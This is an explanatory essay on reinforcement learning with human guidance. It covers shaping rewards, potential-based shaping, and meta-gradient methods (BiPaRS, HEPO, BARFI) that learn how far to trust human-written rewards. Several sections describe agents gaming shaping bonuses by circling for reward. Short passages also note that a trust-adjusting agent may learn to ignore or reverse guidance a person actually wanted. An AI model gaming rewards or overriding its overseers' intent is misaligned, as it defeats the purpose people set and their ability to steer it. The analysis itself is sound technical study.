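# Learning how much to trust human guidance during training

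## What human guidance adds to training, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. After each action, the situation changes and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that indicates how well it did. People who train agents often add their own help, such as bonus points for progress, advice about particular moves, hints at the solution, or judgments about which of two attempts was better. This help can greatly shorten training, but if it is bad, the agent may become skilled at the wrong thing. Researchers have therefore built methods that let the agent learn how much to rely on the help, and even to ignore it or do the opposite. These methods raise a question of authority, because an agent that can learn to disregard a person's mistakes may also disregard their instructions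 in the same way.

### Learning from reward alone

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, set out in the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021). A *state* contains everything about the present situation that matters for the next decision. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state, and a table gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. When there are several rewards, the *true reward* is the one that a method treats as the final measure of success, though it may leave out things that people care about.

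Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 100 on the eighth move adds about 48 to the return at γ = 0.9 and the full 100 at γ = 1.

Many algorithms work by estimating the return. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps a table of Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best entry for the next state.

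An agent learns little until it receives a reward. Zhang and colleagues use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their running example. The state is the image on the screen, the reward is the game score, and the score changes so seldom that the game became a standard test of exploration. In a smaller example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 100 in the top right corner and nothing anywhere else. The shortest route takes eight moves, and an agent that picks at random among up, down, left and right completes it in eight moves about once in 936 attempts. On a nine-by-nine grid, the shortest route takes sixteen moves, and the figure is about once in 330,000. Longer attempts improve the odds, but every attempt that misses the goal earns zero, so the agent can't tell which of its moves were sensible.

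### The forms that guidance takes

A person watching the grid could see immediately that the agent was getting closer to its goal. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who can help an athlete improve without being able to perform as well as the athlete.

A *shaping reward* is an extra reward, written or given by a person, that the designer adds to the true reward to speed up learning. Animal trainers have long worked this way. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) describes a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

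*Feedback* is praise or blame for something the agent did, like a parent's "well done" when a child looks both ways before crossing. *Advice* specifies what to do or change in a particular situation, as when a passenger tells the driver to turn left at the lights. People use both without training. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people would teach robots, one suggestion was to give positive feedback when the robot turns towards the mess, and another was to slow its arm down. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, a form between the two that indicates how to improve an action without specifying the best one.

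A *hint* is partial information about a solution that the learner sees in training but usually not in use, like the first line of a proof given to a pupil in practice but not in the exam. A *prior* is a belief about good actions or valuable states held before any experience, such as a visitor's assumption that an unfamiliar town's station is near the centre. A *preference label* records a person's judgement that one of two answers is better. In work on games and simulated robots, the answers are clips of behaviour a second or two long. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that this can require human feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions.

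The same remark can enter training at different points. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes four. The designer can turn the remark into a reward, treat it as a preference among actions, let it directly affect the action chosen, or build it into the policy so that it steers exploration. Advice that only steers exploration changes which experiences the agent collects, whereas adding a number to the reward changes what the agent is trained to maximise.

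Even correct feedback can mislead an agent if the learning method misinterprets it. Some methods treat praise as a fixed reward for an action. Others treat it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, so the same action earns less praise as the agent improves. People tend to give praise in this second way. If a satisfied trainer gradually stopped praising an action, a method of the first kind would treat the change as a loss of reward. The 2019 survey cites experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues with simulated feedback, in which each algorithm's success depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning the algorithm assumed.

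### A bonus that teaches the agent to circle

The clearest failures come from shaping rewards. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) constructs a small example. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner, where it receives a true reward of 100 and the episode (one attempt) ends. The designer adds a shaping reward of 50 for entering the centre, which is reasonable because the centre is halfway along the route. But the agent receives the bonus on every entry, so it can keep collecting it by stepping out of the centre and back in.

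On the five-by-five grid, ignoring discounting for now, an agent at the centre can reach the goal in four moves and receive a one-time reward of 100. In the same four moves, it can instead step out of the centre and back in twice, which gives a reward of 2 × 50 = 100 and lets it continue. From the third lap on, circling gives more total reward than going straight to the goal.

Even with discounting, circling the centre has a higher return than going to the goal. At γ = 0.9, the direct route from the starting corner has a return of about 84, with 36 from one pass through the centre and 48 from the goal. Walking to the centre and circling there for ever has a return of about 192, but a true return of zero. On this layout, any bonus above 25 makes circling the better policy at every discount factor below 1.

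A smaller bonus could fix this, but the safe size depends on the discount factor γ and the goal's position, which have nothing to do with whether the centre is a good place to be. The safe size is about 15 at γ = 0.9 and about 2 at γ = 0.99. Parr says that balancing the scales of the rewards in such repairs is tricky in practice.

The circling agent has found the best policy for the sum of the two rewards, so the learning itself has not failed. A better algorithm would only find the same policy sooner.

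Researchers ran into this problem well before anyone built examples of it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the fault with a simple calculation. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal adds 3. One move forward and one move back then give (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by moving back and forth. Parr describes the same fault in a robot footballer that, when rewarded for getting the ball, "vibrates" against it and never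 tries to score.

### Potential-based shaping

Klassen's arithmetic suggests the cure, which is to charge for every retreat what the designer pays for the matching advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, which one can picture as the height of the ground at that point. A move from state s to state s' then earns the shaping reward

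F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is the discounted change in height. This is *potential-based shaping*.

In a loop from state A to B to C and back to A, with γ = 1, the bonuses are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C). Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero whatever the scores are.

The halfway bonus becomes harmless in the same way if the centre has a potential of 50 and every other square has a potential of zero. With γ = 1, entering the centre adds 50 and leaving it subtracts 50, so a lap gives no net reward, while the direct route gives the 100 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, entering adds 0.9 × 50 = 45. Leaving subtracts 50, but this penalty comes one move later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 50 = 45 and still cancels the bonus exactly.

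In general, the discounted bonuses over a run of T moves add up to γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the terms in between cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

This guarantees that a policy is optimal for the true reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the true reward alone. Klassen points out that the subtraction applies to all policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer can assume something further about the task. The original halfway bonus is of another form, because it rewards entering the centre but does not penalise leaving it.

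*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) collects the conditions for the guarantee. Usually, every state where an episode can stop must have a potential of zero. Suppose the grid had a dead end with a potential of 200 that also ended the episode. The agent would gain 200 on arrival, never lose it by leaving, and prefer the dead end to the goal. Another condition is that the potential of each state stays fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko relaxed this in 2012 by allowing potentials to change, provided that each departure and each arrival uses the potential at that moment. The formula also applies only to states, so it can't use a remark about an action, such as "that was the wrong turn". Designers who extend it to cover actions lose the guarantee, and Gupta and colleagues measured some bad results.

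### Safe, but no judge of quality

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping does no more for a Q-learning agent than a change in its initial Q-values would. He compared an agent that receives the shaping reward F with one that receives no shaping but starts with each entry in its table higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same updates throughout.

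A single step with no true reward shows why. Each agent moves from a state with potential 10 to a state with potential 20, with γ = 0.9. The first agent starts with a table of zeros and receives F = 18 − 10 = 8, so its estimate is off by 8. The second agent starts with estimates of 10 for the state it leaves and 20 for the state it enters. Its target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so its estimate of 10 is also off by 8. Wiewiora proves that the two errors stay equal at every update, so the tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, and the common rules for choosing actions depend only on how the actions' values differ, so the two agents behave alike. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same of agents that use a neural network instead of a table.

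In tabular Q-learning, a potential acts as an initial guess at each state's value, which experience then corrects. The ideal guess is the state's true value, the best return obtainable from it. With that as the potential, every state's remaining value is zero and there is almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues tried to approximate this ideal on a grid where each move gives a reward of -1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. This approach works when the designer already has a fair idea of the state values.

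A poor guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora recalls earlier results on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time before the agent first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values, in an environment without chance, that time grows only polynomially. Parr says a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. That helps less when training stops well before reaching the best policy, as it often does on large problems.

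Bahrpeyma makes the general point that the theorems establish that a shaping reward is safe, but not that it helps. Potential-based shaping treats an expert's scores and a careless beginner's scores the same way, and never compares Φ with anything. It limits the harm from bad guidance by preventing any guidance, good or bad, from changing which policy is best.

An agent that is to rely on good guidance and *downweight* (discount) bad guidance needs a standard to judge it against. If that standard is the true reward, the 50-point bonus for the centre square is a mistake. But suppose the person who wrote the bonus wanted the agent to visit the centre, perhaps to check a gauge there, and never included that wish in the reward for reaching the goal. The bonus is still badly written, because it rewards endless laps, but an agent that learned to ignore it would go straight to the corner by any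 route and leave the gauge unread, with a perfect score. The rewards are 50 and 100 points whether or not the person wanted the agent to visit the centre. Any method that adjusts its trust in human guidance therefore needs a standard for judging that guidance, and the right standard can't be determined from those numbers.

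## Learning a weight for each piece of human reward

The simplest standard counts guidance as good if an agent that learns from it earns more true reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on that standard to address the familiar difficulty of choosing reward values. Someone who trains an agent to play the shooting game Doom knows that picking up objects is good and losing health is bad, but not what numbers to attach to those events, and usually tries many versions. The method leaves the person's numbers as they are and learns during training how much weight to give them. It is called BiPaRS (pronounced "bypass"), short for bi-level optimisation of parameterised reward shaping.

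As Bahrpeyma recounts, Sorg and colleagues set out the general template for this idea in 2010 by treating the reward itself as something to adjust until the agent did well. A 2019 method learned how to mix several shaping rewards, but it assumed that all of them were helpful and required the weights to add up to one. BiPaRS drops both restrictions. It also gives a separate weight to each pair of state and action, so the agent can rely on a person's guidance in one situation and disregard it in another.

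### Two levels of learning

The agent trains on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r(s,a) + z(s,a) · f(s,a)

Here r is the true reward for taking action a in state s, f is the shaping reward that the person wrote, and z is the *shaping weight*. A weight of 1 adds the person's reward as written, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight turns a bonus into a penalty. On the five-by-five grid, a weight of 0.3 would cut the 50-point bonus for the centre to 15 points, its safe size at γ = 0.9, without anyone rewriting it.

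A small neural network with adjustable parameters φ produces the weights, and the policy has its own parameters θ. Training them together is *bi-level optimisation*, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The lower level adjusts θ so that the policy earns as much adjusted reward as possible. The upper level adjusts φ so that the resulting policy earns as much true reward as possible. The weights affect the game only through the policy, so the only way to score them is to see how well the agent does after training on them.

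Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A has a true reward of 1 and action B has a true reward of 0, but the person has mistakenly put a bonus of 2 on B. Weighting the bonus by z makes the adjusted rewards 1 for A and 2z for B. A fully trained agent then always chooses B if z is above 0.5, for a true reward of 0, and always chooses A if z is below 0.5, for a true reward of 1.

At exactly 0.5 the two actions tie, and the true return depends on how the agent breaks the tie. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules this out with the condition that either the lower level has a single best policy or all its best policies earn the same true reward.

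Away from 0.5, a small change in the weight, such as from 1 to 0.99, doesn't change what a fully trained agent does, so the agent's true return doesn't show which way to move the weight. BiPaRS avoids this problem by alternating small updates to the policy and the weights instead of waiting for training to finish.

### How a change of weight reaches the policy

BiPaRS works with *policy-gradient* methods. Instead of keeping a table of Q-values and choosing actions from it, these methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, shifting them after each batch of experience in the direction that raises the return. The upper level needs a direction of the same kind for φ, and Hu and colleagues prove that it is

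∇J(φ) = average over experience of [ ∇φ log π(s,a) · Q(s,a) ]

J(φ) is the true return of the policy that the weights produce. Q(s,a) is the expected true return after taking action a in state s. ∇φ log π(s,a) measures how much a small change in the weights would raise or lower the policy's probability of choosing that action. Following this gradient changes the weights so that actions with high true returns become more likely.

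The agent can estimate Q from experience in the usual way. The other factor is harder to estimate because φ does not appear in the policy and affects it only through training. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations, which require very different amounts of computation.

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the weights for each state as an input alongside the state. It is then routine to calculate how the policy's output changes with the weights. The task stays the same because each state comes with exactly one set of weights. This option needs the least computation, an amount that grows in proportion to m, the number of parameters in the weight function. But it captures only the policy's immediate response to its input, which can differ from what the policy would have learned under another reward.

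The *one-step meta-gradient* follows the effect through training, but only through the latest update. A *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the policy's later performance with respect to the settings that governed its training. The update in question is

new θ = θ + α · Σ g(s,a) · Q̃(s,a)

where α is the step size, g is the direction that makes the action more probable, and Q̃ is the return in adjusted reward. The method treats the old θ as fixed, so the weights enter only through Q̃. The true rewards inside Q̃ don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of the derivative. What remains is a discounted sum of the person's rewards f, each multiplied by the change in its weight.

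Computing this directly takes on the order of n × m operations for each sample of experience, where n is the number of parameters in the policy and m is the number in the weight function. Hu and colleagues reduce this to n + m by reordering the multiplications. For a policy with 1,000 parameters and a weight function with 300, this means roughly 1,300 operations per sample instead of 300,000.

The *accumulated meta-gradient*, which Hu and colleagues call incremental meta-gradient learning, drops the assumption that the old policy is fixed. Earlier weights shaped that policy too, so the method tracks how θ depends on φ and updates this record every round. This requires the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, for each sample, and the computation per sample grows with n³, where n is the number of policy parameters. With 1,000 parameters, that is on the order of a billion operations per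 sample. For a simulated humanoid robot, Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy to two layers of 32 units and leave out the second-order term.

The extra computation doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that the usual ways of estimating the Hessian always add bias and can also add variance. Some later methods avoid the Hessian. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* uses no second-order terms, and other work uses implicit gradients, which are computed from the trained policy without retracing the steps that led to it.

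All three versions of BiPaRS also need more experience per round than ordinary training. The agent first acts under the adjusted reward to update its policy, then acts again with the new policy in the original task to collect the true rewards needed to update the weights.

### Why the wrong bonus ends up reversed

The two-action case is small enough to work through by hand with the one-step meta-gradient. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of choosing A, so θ = 0 gives even odds. The weight z starts at 1, which adds the bonus in full.

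The expected adjusted reward is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 2z. Its derivative in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z), which at even odds is

0.25(1 − 2z)

At z = 1 this equals −0.25. With a step size of 1, the wrong bonus moves θ from 0 to −0.25, which lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.44 and makes the agent more likely to choose B.

The upper level now works out how a different weight would have changed this result. The new θ is 0.25(1 − 2z), so raising z by a small amount lowers θ by half that amount. The true return is simply p, because A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and p changes with θ at a rate of 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246. Multiplying the two gives

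derivative of true return in z = −0.5 × 0.246 ≈ −0.12

A lower weight would have given a higher true return, so the weight goes down.

This pressure continues below z = 0, the point where the agent ignores the bonus. At z = 0 the policy update raises the probability of A to 0.56, and the derivative is again about −0.12. At z = −1 the derivative is about −0.11. In this example the derivative is always a negative number multiplied by two positive ones, so it stays negative even when its magnitude shrinks.

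A negative weight helps because the bonus, though wrong, identifies the worse action exactly. At z = −1 the adjusted reward for B is −2, so the gap between the actions is 3 instead of 1, and the first update towards A is three times as large as with no bonus. A fully trained agent would choose A at any weight below 0.5, so the negative weight doesn't improve its final behaviour. The one-step calculation favours a negative weight only because it makes the agent learn faster.

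The table continues the calculation, with a step size of 1 for both the weight and the policy, and compares the result with two agents whose weights never change.

| Rounds | Learned weight | Chance of A, learned weight | Chance of A, bonus ignored (z = 0) | Chance of A, bonus added in full (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 34% | 76% | 24% |
| 10 | −0.12 | 50% | 87% | 13% |
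| 20 | −0.61 | 94% | 94% | 6% |
| 30 | −0.64 | 97% | 96% | 4% |

The agent with the learned weight gets worse at first. It spends about ten rounds undoing the harm of the bonus, catches up after 20 rounds with an agent that never had the bonus, and then does slightly better. The weight settles because its updates shrink once the policy has nearly stopped choosing B.

The accumulated meta-gradient would change the weight more than the one-step method would. After the second round, the one-step method estimates the weight's effect on θ as about −0.49. Including the first round's effect roughly doubles this to −0.98.

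The weight would change in the same way if the person had wanted B for a reason that the true reward leaves out, such as the gauge in the centre of the grid. The agent would then learn to avoid what the person had asked for.

### The cart-pole tests

Hu and colleagues ran their main tests on cart-pole, a standard small control problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright on it. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays too far, or 200 steps have passed, so the best possible score is 200. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise. The agent chooses only the direction of each push in the discrete version, but also chooses the force in the continuous version.

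Each test lasted 1.2 million training steps, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, so comparing seeds shows how much the outcome depends on luck. The underlying learner was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. One comparison method added the shaping reward as written. Another, dynamic potential-based advice, converts any reward into a potential. Its designers claimed that it leaves the best policy unchanged, but Bahrpeyma notes that Behboudian and colleagues later refuted this.

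The first test used helpful guidance, giving the agent a reward of 0.1 whenever it pushed in the direction that brings the pole back towards upright. In the discrete version, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps, while every method that used the guidance came close to 200. In the continuous version, PPO alone already did well, and the gap was small. The weights all started at 1.0. In the continuous version, they rose to 1.5 with the one-step meta-gradient and 1.8 with the accumulated one, and they also rose with explicit mapping. Plain addition did well too, so the test shows only that BiPaRS doesn't discard helpful guidance.

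Next, Hu and colleagues reversed the guidance, so the agent lost 0.1 whenever it brought the pole closer to upright. Plain addition and the potential-based method stayed at low scores throughout. In the continuous version, both meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without guidance, and explicit mapping reached about 130. In the discrete version, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO without guidance.

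As in the two-action case, the weights became negative, and they grew large. In Hu and colleagues' plots, the scale for the average weight runs down to about −40 in the continuous version and −100 in the discrete one. A weight of −40 turns a penalty of 0.1 for each correcting push into a reward of 4, four times the size of the true penalty for dropping the pole. At that weight, the person's reversed guidance supplies most of the reward that the agent trains on. The cart-pole set-up did not limit the weights, although in a separate experiment on the joint torques of simulated robots, the researchers kept them between −1 and 1.

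A follow-up test reused the weights learned from the harmful guidance to train new policies from scratch. These policies learned much faster and ended up better than those trained with unguided PPO. This is good evidence that the reversal had extracted real information from the bad advice. It also suggests that bad advice does most of its harm early, while the weights are still falling.

The learning rate for the weights was 50 times higher in the tests with harmful and random guidance than in the test with helpful guidance, which makes the harmful test less impressive. Hu and colleagues explain that they wanted the weights to move quickly away from 1.0. But that means they chose the setting knowing that the guidance was bad, and someone with guidance of unknown quality couldn't do that.

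The two-action case shows how much such a choice can matter. If the step size for the weight is 0.02 instead of 1, the policy settles on B before the weight has changed much. Once the agent almost never tries A, the weight nearly stops changing, at about 0.98, and the agent goes on choosing the wrong action. Step sizes in cart-pole aren't comparable with those in the example, but the same kind of risk exists there, because the weights must change before the policy settles.

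With random guidance, drawn from between −1 and 1, BiPaRS again did better than the comparison methods. Explicit mapping did best in the continuous version of the task, at about 170 steps, and all three BiPaRS variants reached about 150 in the discrete version. PPO reached 170 in the discrete version without guidance, so the agent would have done better there by ignoring the person. Random guidance has no consistent error to reverse, and Hu and colleagues point out that it is hard to correct because very similar situations can carry opposite signals.

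### One weight or many

In the helpful and harmful tests, the guidance was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, and the learned weights differed only slightly between situations. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler method with a single weight for the whole task. In the continuous version of the task, it learned better and faster than every other method, with both helpful and harmful guidance. This is probably because every sample of experience helps set that one weight, whereas a weight function has to be learned separately for each kind of situation.

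To create a case where separate weights could help, the researchers made half the guidance wrong. The agent gained 0.1 for correcting the pole when it leaned right, but lost 0.1 for correcting it when it leaned left. BiPaRS now did best, and the single weight lost its advantage because any value that suited one side was wrong for the other.

In a map of 100 states, the weights that explicit mapping learned vary considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle. The map's scale is marked from 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that the method strengthened or weakened the guidance in those states without reversing it. The test shows that the weights can vary usefully between states, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find and reverse exactly the guidance that is wrong.

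The choice between the two versions depends on how the human guidance is likely to be wrong. If a designer got a sign or a scale wrong, the error is the same everywhere and a single weight can fix it. When a trainer understands some situations and not others, only separate weights can fix the errors, and the agent needs more experience to learn them.

### Methods that ignore guidance but don't reverse it

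Some methods can reverse a reward by giving it a negative weight, while others let the weight go no lower than zero. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a language model with an extra reward whose weight is either 1 or 0. The reward stays on for a minimum number of evaluations. After that, the training program switches it off if the best development score has improved by less than a threshold over a fixed number of recent evaluations.

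This approach needs no derivatives and can't turn the designer's reward against its purpose. But it is less precise, because it only detects that progress has stopped, which can happen for many reasons. A harmful reward can also stay on for as long as the model keeps improving despite it.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, put the adjustable number on the true reward instead. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side, one on the person's reward alone and one on the combination

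(1 + α) · true reward + person's reward

When the combined policy earns less true reward than the policy that follows only the person, α rises and the true reward counts for more. When the combined policy earns more, α falls, though never below zero. The person's reward has a weight of 1/(1 + α) relative to the true reward, which can approach zero but can't become negative.

Lee and colleagues also asked non-experts to write rewards for simulated robot tasks, which is a more realistic test of human error than flipping a reward's sign. Ordinary training on those rewards often failed, while HEPO could match the performance achieved with expert-written rewards.

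But HEPO's protection depends on the person's reward being at least partly right. In the two-action case, a policy that follows only the bonus always chooses B and earns a true reward of zero. Every policy earns at least that much, so α does not rise, and the agent keeps choosing B for the bonus. BiPaRS avoids this because it considers how the true return would change with a different weight, whereas HEPO only checks whether the agent is doing worse than a policy that follows the bonus alone.

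### What the method costs and what it can't do

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, object that BiPaRS needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. The cart-pole test with a harmful starting reward shows that this is too strong. But the reward does have to be informative, and the poor results with random guidance support this. Mguni and colleagues also warn that changing the reward during training can keep the policy from converging and mislead the agent while the changes are under way. The dip to 34 per cent in the two-action case is a small example.

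In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma concludes that bi-level methods are relevant when human knowledge may be unreliable, because the upper level checks the guidance against something outside it. Their main drawback is computational overhead, which the review rates as high. Another is variation between random seeds. If a method estimates the value of a shaping reward by comparing whole training runs, luck can make one run look better than another. This affects BiPaRS less directly because it takes its gradient from within a single run, but comparing it with other methods still requires many seeds.

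BiPaRS can distinguish good guidance from bad, but it also gives up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma found no additive shaping method with both properties. Of the 21 entries the review counts, six adjust the shaping reward based on measured performance, and none of those six provably preserves the best policy. The review presents this as a pattern in the literature, since nobody has shown that the two properties are incompatible.

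In the review, Bahrpeyma recommends testing any such method with deliberately misleading guidance, and credits Hu and colleagues with doing so. Bahrpeyma also recommends putting equal effort into tuning each method in a comparison, and including a version with the adaptation frozen to separate the value of adapting from the value of the reward itself. The test with reused weights comes close to a frozen version. The higher learning rate for bad guidance is the kind of tuning that makes a comparison harder to interpret.

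A more basic limit is that BiPaRS can't create a bonus where the person's reward is zero, because it only multiplies that reward by a weight. If a designer rewards the agent for entering the centre of the grid but forgets the square where it has to pick up a key, BiPaRS can shrink, enlarge or reverse the bonus for the centre, but it can't add one for reaching the key.

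## Learning a new reward from the human one

To fix omissions like the missing bonus for the key, researchers have built methods that learn a new reward based partly on the person's reward.

### The best reward to learn from

A reward can measure whether the agent has done well, and it can also be what the agent learns from. Singh and colleagues separated these two roles in work published in 2009 and 2010. In their framework, the *optimal reward* for a given agent and environment is the one that leads the agent to earn the most true reward after training on it, even if it looks nothing like the true reward.

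*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) explains why the two can differ. Every real agent has limited memory, computation and data, and a well-chosen reward can make up for those limits. For example, an agent that plans only three moves ahead on the five-by-five grid can't detect a goal eight moves from its starting corner. A small reward for each step closer solves the problem without changing the goal.

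Singh and colleagues found such rewards by trying every candidate in a set, which is impractical for large problems. Sorg and colleagues replaced the search with gradients, but only for agents that plan ahead with a model of the task. Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their method adds a learned reward to the true one and adjusts it with a one-step meta-gradient, as BiPaRS later did. They tested it on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots, and it improved performance on most but not all of them.

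That method uses no human guidance, and neither does ROSA, which Mguni and colleagues proposed as an alternative to BiPaRS. ROSA trains a second agent to build the shaping reward from scratch. This agent receives a fixed penalty each time it switches the shaping on, so it learns to do so only in states where the benefit outweighs the penalty. Bad human guidance can't harm these methods, but they also can't benefit from good guidance, such as a designer's knowledge that the centre of the grid is halfway to the goal.

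### What BARFI learns

Gupta and colleagues designed BARFI (pronounced "bur-fee", like the South Asian sweet) to make use of such knowledge without trusting it completely. The agent trains on

learned reward = φ₁ + φ₂ · r_p + φ₃ · r_aux

Here r_p is the true reward, which Gupta and colleagues call the primary reward, and r_aux is the person's shaping reward. The coefficient φ₃ is a shaping weight like the one in BiPaRS. The coefficient φ₂ strengthens or weakens the true reward during training. The term φ₁ is a new reward that the method learns. It can be positive where the other two rewards are zero, so it could supply the missing bonus for the key. In most of the experiments, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ all vary from state to state.

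BARFI also learns the discount factor that the agent trains with, written here as γ_in. The whole problem is then to choose φ and γ_in to maximise

J(θ*) − λ · γ_in

where θ* is the policy that training produces from the learned reward and γ_in, and J is its true return. The true reward therefore appears in both levels. At the lower level it is an ingredient that φ₂ can shrink, but at the upper level it is the fixed standard for judging everything else.

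Because φ₁ is flexible, the learned reward can also compensate for faults in the learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient methods leave out a discount factor that the exact gradient requires, which can bias them towards worse policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that some learned reward would make such a method produce the correct updates. The proof shows only that this reward exists, and finding it from experience may be difficult.

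### Why the discount factor carries a penalty

Without the second term, λ · γ_in, using the person's reward would often not improve the upper-level objective. Setting φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1 and φ₃ = 0 trains the agent on the true reward alone. If training runs until it finds the best policy, that policy earns the highest possible J, so ignoring the person is always one of the best solutions, however good the guidance is. J measures only the final policy, so it doesn't reflect the faster learning that good guidance offers.

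The penalty breaks the tie by favouring rewards that work even when the agent is short-sighted. Suppose the grid has a reward of 100 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. At γ_in = 0.5, the goal adds only 0.78 to the return from the starting corner, and at γ_in = 0 only the final move earns any credit. But if the learned reward gives the agent credit for every step closer to the goal, an agent with γ_in = 0 can still find the shortest route. With a reward that allows a low γ_in, the agent learns almost immediately whether an action was good.

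Gupta and colleagues considered favoring learned reward functions that are non-zero in many states, but rejected the idea because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is non-zero almost everywhere and still gives the agent no information about which way to go.

In the grid world they set λ to 4, so the penalty could subtract at most 4 points, compared with the 100 earned for reaching the goal. That is enough to break ties but too little to make giving up the goal worthwhile. But the penalty favours prompt feedback from any source. If φ₁ learns to provide it, the agent can score well without the person's reward. Human guidance has an advantage only because it is available from the start, whereas φ₁ must be learned from experience.

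### Differentiating through finished training

To improve φ, BARFI has to estimate how a small change in the learned reward would change the fully trained policy. It does this with an *implicit gradient*, which relies on training having converged, rather than a one-step meta-gradient.

Let Δ(θ, φ) be the average update that the learning algorithm would make to a policy θ under the reward φ. Once training has converged, the policy no longer moves, so

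Δ(θ*, φ) = 0

This is true for every φ. If φ changes slightly, θ* must therefore shift by exactly the amount that brings the update back to zero. Write A for the rate at which the update changes with φ when the policy is fixed, and H for the rate at which it changes with θ when the reward is fixed. The two effects must cancel:

A + H · (dθ*/dφ) = 0

so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A. Multiplying by the effect of the policy on the true return gives the direction for the upper level:

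dJ/dφ = −(dJ/dθ) · H⁻¹ · A

The calculation is like finding where a marble settles after someone tilts its bowl. The resting point depends on the tilt and on how steep the bowl is near the bottom, but not on the marble's path.

The formula requires a resting point, but the two-action case has none because full training pushes θ towards infinity. Gupta and colleagues address this with a second penalty, on large policy parameters, which keeps the policy slightly uncertain so it responds smoothly to changes in the reward.

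With a penalty of (0.25/2)θ² and the wrong bonus added in full (z = 1), the two-action policy settles at θ = −0.84, which gives a 30 per cent chance of choosing the better action. At this θ, A = −0.42 and H = −0.33, so θ* changes with z at a rate of −1.26. The true return changes with θ at a rate of 0.21. The derivative of the true return with respect to z is the product of these rates, about −0.27, so the weight on the wrong bonus should fall.

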